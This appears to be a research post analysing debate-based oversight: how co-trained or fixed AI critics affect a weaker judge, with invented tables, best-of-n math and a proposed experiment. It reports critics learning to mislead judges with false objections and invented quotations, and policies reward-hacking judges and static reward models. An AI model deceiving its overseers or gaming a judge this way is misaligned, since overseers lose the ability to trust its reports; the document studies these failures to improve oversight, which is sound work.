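A proposer can improve under such a judge because training compares its solutions to the same problem with one another. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each problem and subtracted the proposer's average reward from each of its rewards. A solution whose reward is above that average becomes more likely, even if the judge usually rejects it.

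Suppose four of the eight solutions are correct. The acceptance rates below are invented, and the rewards are averages over many votes.

| | Before the critic learns to object | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts correct solutions | 90% | 20% |
| Judge accepts wrong solutions | 30% | 5% |
| Average reward in the group | 0.60 | 0.125 |
| Relative reward of a correct solution | +0.30 | +0.075 |
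| Relative reward of a wrong solution | −0.30 | −0.075 |
| Judge's agreement with the truth | 80% | 57.5% |

The judge has become much less accurate, but training still pushes the proposer towards correct solutions. In the selection model, where only the ratio of acceptance rates matters, the proposer would even improve faster, because the judge now accepts correct solutions four times as often as wrong ones, up from three times.

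The judge's agreement with the truth can fall simply because the policy improves. If six of the eight solutions are correct and the judge still accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, agreement falls to about 39%, because the judge has more correct solutions to reject. This can't fully explain the decline that Wells and colleagues saw, since the judge also became more likely to reject any given correct solution.

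The harsh judge makes learning noisier. If it votes only once per debate, it rejects all eight solutions in about a third of the groups with four correct solutions, and the proposer learns nothing from those groups. If the judge accepts correct solutions as rarely as wrong ones, training no longer favours correct solutions, which may have happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

Elasky and colleagues argue that wrongly accepting a bad answer is more harmful than wrongly rejecting a good one, since the first teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds reward. This slightly understates the harm of false rejections when rewards are relative. If the judge accepts one solution out of eight, that solution gets +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125, including the correct ones. Random false rejections average out. But if false objections work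 especially well against short proofs, for example, the proposer will learn to avoid short proofs, even sound ones.

Critics had no such side effect in the untrained debates that Elasky and colleagues studied. In the three model pairings where debate helped, the critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as it did without the critic. Those critics were free to agree with the proposer and were not rewarded for winning.

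### Making false objections costly

Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. Suppose a false objection sways the judge with probability q, the proposer exposes it with probability f, and exposure costs the critic c. The critic then gains on average

q − f·c

With q = 0.6 and f = 0.3, the penalty has to exceed 2 before false objections stop paying.

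A large penalty can also discourage true objections. Suppose c = 2.5 and the critic finds a real but subtle flaw. If the objection would persuade the judge half the time but wrongly incur the penalty a quarter of the time, the critic would lose 0.125 on average by raising it. The critic does better by leaving such flaws unreported.

Someone also has to decide whether an objection is spurious. The proposer would gain by calling every objection spurious, and the critic has already learned to mislead the judge. A penalty for spurious objections therefore needs a more reliable check than the judge's opinion.

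*RLAC* tests its critic's objections on a task where the facts are easy to look up. When the policy writes a biography, the critic picks the claim most likely to be false, and a program checks it against Wikipedia. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true, so it learns to avoid objecting to true claims. With an 8-billion-parameter model, *RLAC* produced biographies with a factual precision of 0.889, compared with 0.867 for a method that checks every claim, and used less than a fifth as many checks.

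This critic could still cheat by attributing a false claim to an answer that never made it, much as DeepMind's critics invented quotations. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts the method to questions about video clips and adds a frozen model that first checks whether the claim comes from the quoted passage. But this validator is a copy of the model that the policy and critic started from, so a critic might learn to fool it too.

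Wells and colleagues' other proposed repair is to have both players write their closing statements at the same time. The critic could then no longer tailor its last attack to the proposer's closing statement, but it could still concede at first and raise a new objection at the end, when the proposer could not answer. The rules would therefore also have to bar new objections from closing statements. Even then, the critic would face no penalty for a false objection. Giving the proposer the last word goes further, and at DeepMind it helped the handicapped judge, though the critic kept bluffing. Wells and colleagues acknowledge that each repair might only expose a subtler failure, and they had not yet tested either one.

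### Rewarding the critic for being right

Another approach is to give the critic a reason to agree with correct answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?* proposes a game in which both players score zero if they agree on a correct answer and both lose points if they agree on a wrong one. If they disagree, one wins and the other loses. If a win adds one point and a loss subtracts one, the critic gains on average from a false objection only if it sways the judge more than half the time. This would deter unconvincing false objections, but not a critic that can usually fool the judge. Tests of the game in training were planned, but no results had been reported.

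*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a cooperative critic needs a separate reward for accurate verdicts. The critic comments on a fixed model's answer, and the model then revises it. One reward gave the critic 1 when a wrong answer became right and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. The critic became too aggressive, and its advice kept turning right answers into wrong ones. Rewards based on whether the revised answer was right, or on how much it had improved, made the critic too cautious to correct many errors. Each reward made the critic better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

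Xi and colleagues therefore first trained the critic only to judge whether an answer was correct. They then added a reward for successful revisions while continuing to reward correct verdicts. This made training stable and improved both the critic's verdicts and its ability to guide revisions, but both stages required questions with known answers.

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, builds accuracy into the game. It addresses a weakness of earlier debate designs, which let a dishonest player break a false claim into parts and hide the flaw in one that is too hard to check. In the new design, one player, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and a second player, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks the smaller claim whose estimate it expects to be most wrong and breaks that down further, and this repeats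 until a claim is simple enough for a trusted checker.

At Harvard, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play this game for *When Debate Fails*. The estimator's penalty for each claim was (y − p)², where p is the probability it gave that the claim was true, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Doubting a true claim therefore raises the penalty, from 0.01 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.49 at 0.3. The questions were about long passages. Both players started from a Llama model with only one billion parameters, and stronger commercial models acted as the checker.

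The prover and estimator learned very little. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no upward trend. The prover barely changed from its starting point, and its average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not do clearly better. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator put every probability near 0.5. An estimate of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false, so it is safe but uninformative.

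The theory assumes a well-calibrated estimator, sensible breakdowns of claims, players that respond to each other's strategies and a reliable checker. Guan and Hou report that all four assumptions failed under reinforcement learning. In their abstract, they describe agents exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, but the results mostly show agents failing to learn anything. They call the failures structural but list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards among the limitations. They also say that the results do not refute the theory.

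### A critic that human raters can trust

Kenton and colleagues allow their critic to lie, and compare it to a defence attorney, who has to argue the case whether or not the client is guilty. The runs by Wells and colleagues give this view some support, since the proposer improved while the critic misled the judge.

Human raters are a harder case because, unlike a frozen judge, they remember what the critic did in earlier debates. After seeing it condemn one answer after another, they may distrust correct answers, or they may ignore the critic and miss the real flaws it reports. No experiment described here has measured either effect during training, but Jain and colleagues found that an assistant's reasoning can mislead people even when the interface warns them about it.

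Human votes are also expensive. With the invented acceptance rates above, once the critic has learned to object to everything, it takes about 11 times as many votes to tell correct solutions from wrong ones with the same confidence. If developers use the votes to train a reward model, it will learn to give low scores to the kinds of correct answers that raters wrongly rejected. It will keep doing so after the developers have fixed the critic, unless they also replace the votes.

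So a critic that works with human raters needs a reward for honesty that does not depend on persuading them. Developers could mix in answers they know to be correct or flawed and reward the critic for telling them apart, as Xi and colleagues did. They could also use these answers to check whether raters were losing trust in correct work. On tasks without known answers, experts could spend longer checking a sample of the critic's objections, and developers could reduce its reward for false ones, much as CriticGPT's contractors marked critiques down for invented bugs. The critic could still learn which false objections the experts miss, but it would no longer be rewarded for every objection that a hurried rater believes.

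## Whether a fixed critic is enough

A co-trained critic takes more resources than a fixed one and can learn to attack everything, so developers would benefit if a fixed critic worked as well. Kenton and colleagues think it doesn't, because their fixed critics did no better than a judge alone. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, found something close to the opposite in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*. A fixed critic gave almost all of the benefit, and making it stronger added nothing they could detect. But they imitated training by sampling many answers and keeping the best, without training any models, so how far their result applies depends on how closely this resembles a long training run.

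### Letting both players choose

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and returns the one a judge scores highest. The model's weights stay the same, but selection shifts its output toward answers the judge scores highly, as some training would.

Gould and colleagues apply this to both players. For each problem, they sample many solutions and many critiques of each solution. The judge reads each solution with each of its critiques and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. For each solution, the critic picks the critique that lowers this probability the most. The proposer then picks the solution with the highest probability after that critique.

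Here is an invented example with three solutions and two critiques of each:

| Solution | Judge alone | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B, wrong, and one critique exposes it | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| C, wrong, and both critiques expose it | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, the proposer picks C. A fixed critic chooses between a solution's two critiques at random, so the proposer picks B, which has the highest average score. An optimised critic always chooses the more damaging critique, so the proposer picks A, which has the highest minimum score and is the only correct solution. This last result depends on the critiques being honest. If the second critique of A were a persuasive false objection that lowered A's score to 0.30, the proposer would pick B, whose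 minimum score is 0.40.

The real procedure can also make each player choose more or less strictly. From a pool of N answers, it draws n with replacement and keeps the best, which gives the answer ranked r-th from the bottom a probability of

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r−1)/N)ⁿ

In a pool of 50, the top answer has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. The team can therefore vary the pressure on each player separately without generating new answers.

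### What the critic added

Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both proposer and critic, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off to save money. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model that answered only yes or no. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles with coloured grids) and miniF2F-Lean (proofs in Lean, which a computer can check). Sonnet had solved each question in one to four of eight attempts. The team sampled 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique, which cost about $500 per question.

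When the proposer selected against the judge alone on LiveCodeBench, its win rate rose but its accuracy fell. On ARC-AGI-1, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding an unoptimised critic reduced the overfitting on LiveCodeBench and miniF2F-Lean. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer helped further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but made results worse on miniF2F-Lean, where giving the proposer extra thinking worked better than debate.

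Letting the critic choose the most damaging of ten critiques barely changed the proposer's accuracy in any of the three domains. Gould and colleagues call this inconclusive. Stricter selection bases the estimate on fewer critiques, which makes it noisier, so they could have missed a small gain.

The effect also varied between questions, which the average does not show. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, the stronger critic helped, usually by finding an input on which the program fails. In one of them, a token starts at the centre of a tree with N arms of length M and moves at random, and the program has to output the average number of moves until the token has visited every point. Sonnet had guessed a formula from the single sample in the problem. In a weak critique, the critic tried the formula on small cases and concluded that it matched each time, and the judge still gave the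 solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic tried two arms of length one and claimed that the formula gives 6 when the right answer is 4, which lowered the judge's estimate to zero.

The correct answer is 5. The first move reaches one end, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other end takes three more moves on average. The formula does fail on this input, so the judge's verdict was right, but the counterexample it accepted was miscalculated. Selecting the most damaging critique rewards whatever persuades the judge, even if the calculation is wrong.

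On another question, optimising the critic did harm. The program was wrong, but none of the critic's critiques found an input that made it fail. In the strongest critique, the critic argued that the program's search might skip the best value, tried two examples, and found that the program handled both correctly.

A follow-up analysis in the post's comments shows why the fixed critic was hard to beat. Its score for each solution is an average over many critiques, and averaging alone improved accuracy a lot. Using the same critiques to find the strongest attack added little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. An AI-assisted rater would normally see just one set of comments. Averaging helps when a critic occasionally overlooks a flaw, but not when it never reports the flaw.

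### How hard best-of-n pushes

Gao and colleagues measure how far best-of-n sampling moves a model from its starting point with the formula

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If all possible answers are ranked by score from 0 to 1, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. The average of ln u over those answers is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the same expression as an upper bound, because selection has less effect when answers tie.

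The formula gives 1.4 nats (the unit of KL when using natural logarithms) for best of 10 and 2.05 for best of 20. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, the most that Gao and colleagues tried.

Training can go much further than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods, because they found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement. The methods looked more alike when Gao's team plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Gould and colleagues therefore expect training to move further along roughly the same curve of accuracy against win rate, though they say the correspondence is less straightforward with two players.

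The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ can never exceed n, which gives a simpler limit. Best of 20 can make an answer at most 20 times as likely as it was. The table below applies this limit to flawed answers that always score higher than correct ones, even after the critique. The last column uses the selection model and assumes that 60% of answers are correct at the start, with acceptance rates of 0.8 for flawed answers and 0.7 for correct ones.

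| Flaw's share at the start | After best of 10 | After best of 20 | Training rounds until it is as common as correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 34% | 56% | 20 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 48 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 65 |

The top row supports Gould and colleagues. Best-of-n is very good at finding common flaws, even when the judge prefers them only slightly. With a critic present, the proposer's accuracy had not clearly started to fall at the strongest selection they tried. The fixed critic therefore probably left no common flaw of this kind on most of their questions.

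Their method could easily miss a rare trick. The main pools held 1,400 solutions in total, so a trick that Sonnet uses once in 10,000 solutions had an 87% chance of not appearing. A training run samples many more answers, and each update starts from the policy the previous update produced, so small advantages compound.

During training, a policy can also learn a trick on one question and reuse it on others, as DeepMind's policy did with its fake commentary. In best-of-n, a solution that fools the judge on one problem has no effect on the others, which Gould and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

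A co-trained critic has an advantage over a frozen one only when it has something new to adapt to. Gould and colleagues suggest that optimising the critic may start to help only once the proposer is exploiting the fixed critic, and that they may have stopped before that point. Full training against a fixed evaluator can go wrong. In *Cooper* (2025), training against a static reward model cut a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 54.9% to 38.9%, while updating the reward model along with the policy raised it to 58.0%. But that evaluator gave only scores, so the result does not show how long a fixed critic that writes comments would stay reliable.

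### Which explanations have been tested

Gould and colleagues tested whether their result came largely from using a judge that answered in one word or from their choice of questions. On LiveCodeBench, they let the judge reason before answering and averaged eight of its verdicts. This made the proposer more accurate when there was no critic but otherwise changed little. The general pattern also held with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions the team picked at random from those Sonnet solved only some of the time. The one-word judge and the choice of questions are therefore unlikely to be the main reasons for the result.

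Nobody has tested whether the result would hold under longer optimisation or learning across questions, or compared a critic that selects among its critiques with one that learns to write new ones. In the experiments by Gould and colleagues, the optimised critic is still the same prompted Sonnet. If it mentions a flaw in one critique in a thousand, choosing the best of ten can raise that to at most one in a hundred. Training might teach it to check for the flaw every time.

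The DeepMind result is even harder to interpret because it comes without figures. Kenton and colleagues call their frozen critics "API critics", which suggests ready-made models. Such critics may have conceded too often, whereas Gould and colleagues forbade their own critics to concede.

The runs also differed in training speed. For stability, DeepMind's debate runs used a quarter of the judge-only runs' learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning by itself delays reward hacking, but it can't fully explain the debate results, because those runs passed the judge-only runs' best accuracy and then stayed near their peak. The paper does not give the learning rate for the frozen-critic runs. If it was the higher rate, those critics were critiquing a policy that changed much faster.

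*RLAC* still has the best direct comparison of fixed and adaptive critics in actual training. However, an external validator checked its critics' claims, so the comparison does not show how much adapting the critic helps when a fallible judge makes the final decision.

### When the critic is better than the judge

The two teams may also have used critics of very different quality. Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge, without training any models. They conclude that the critic must be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge is without the critic, and that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

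Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well a judge recognises correct answers and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. One judge that accepted every answer had an accuracy of 60.8%, because that share of the answers was correct, but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* adds mathematics to the paper's code and logic tasks. These are its results for judges that read only the answer and for judges that also read one critique:

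| Task | Critic | Judge | Answer only | Answer and critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 |
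| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The post counts five successes out of eight, including gpt-oss on mathematics. But in its main baseline, the judge also reads the proposer's further arguments for the proposer's answer, and those arguments lowered the gpt-oss judge's score to 0.682. For a developer deciding whether to add a critic, the more relevant baseline is a judge that reads only the answer. Against that baseline, the critic clearly helped in only four of the eight cases.

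One reader objected that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject in more equal numbers, and that debate encourages this balance. The team calculated that this would explain about one point of the 14-point gain over the main baseline for the larger Qwen pair on code.

In the two code pairings where the critic did not help, it classified answers no better than the judge did, or less than a point better. The judges also checked answers less often. Among the correct verdicts that the team reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had verified the answer itself in 67% to 82% without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. In the three pairings where debate helped, the rates ranged from 78% to 100%. The two conditions, a more accurate critic and a judge that keeps checking, failed in the same two pairings, so the data cannot separate their effects. Elasky and colleagues treat their rule as a hypothesis based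 on five pairings.

Where the critic helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so the judge seems to have largely adopted the critic's verdicts. Training a policy with such a pair would be much like training it against those verdicts directly. That is a better reward than the weak judge could give alone, but the policy can still exploit whatever the critic fails to recognise. The critic and judge in every pairing also came from the same developer, so they may overlook the same errors.

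This condition could reconcile the two results on fixed critics. Sonnet 4.6 was much stronger than the judges that Gould and colleagues used. In the DeepMind study, the judge solved about 67% of the problems and the untrained policy solved slightly fewer. If the frozen critics were about as good as that policy, they may not have helped the judge much, whereas the co-trained critic improved during training. This is a guess, because the DeepMind paper does not identify the frozen critics, and skill at solving problems is different from skill at judging solutions.

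Elasky and colleagues measured their critics on answers that nobody had optimised to get past them. As a policy trains, its answers may become optimised to do this, so developers who rely on a frozen critic would need to repeat the measurement on the policy's latest answers.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could settle much of this by training the same policy with the same judge and the same initial critic, freezing the critic in some runs, retraining it on the policy's latest answers every few hundred steps in others, and co-training it in the rest. A fourth group could use a frozen critic taken from the end of a co-trained run, to separate the effect of a critic's skill from that of its ability to adapt. Each version would need several runs, because the differences reported so far are only one or two points.

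The policy should get the same number of training answers, the same learning rate and the same number of judge votes in every run. Matching only the number of steps would not ensure this, because a co-trained run spends part of each step on the critic. The runs should also continue well past the point where a policy trained against the judge alone begins to hack that judge.

The researchers could test whether the runs are long enough by planting a flaw that the frozen critic rarely reports and the judge usually accepts, as Lyu and colleagues planted junk answers. If even this flaw does not spread in the runs with a frozen critic, the absence of other exploits is weak evidence that the policy does not learn them.

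As in the missing experiment with human raters, the researchers would need tasks with hidden answers and would sort the remaining errors at regular intervals. For each wrong answer that the judge accepts, they could ask the critic for, say, 50 critiques to see whether the critic never reports the flaw or the judge ignores the report. They would also count the correct answers that the judge rejects because of false objections.

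If policies learn to evade a frozen critic, a growing share of the errors the judge accepts should be flaws the critic never reports. That share should drop each time the researchers retrain the critic, and stay low if the critic is trained alongside the policy. If the frozen critic is too weak, it should fail to help from the start, and a frozen critic taken from the end of a co-training run should do much better. If co-training mainly teaches the critic to persuade, the judge should reject more and more correct answers.

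A small version would be affordable. The 28 questions that Gould and colleagues used would cost about $14,000 at $500 each. Wells and colleagues spent about $250 on a 100-step debate run, and at that rate, five 1,000-step runs for each of the four kinds of critic would cost about $50,000.
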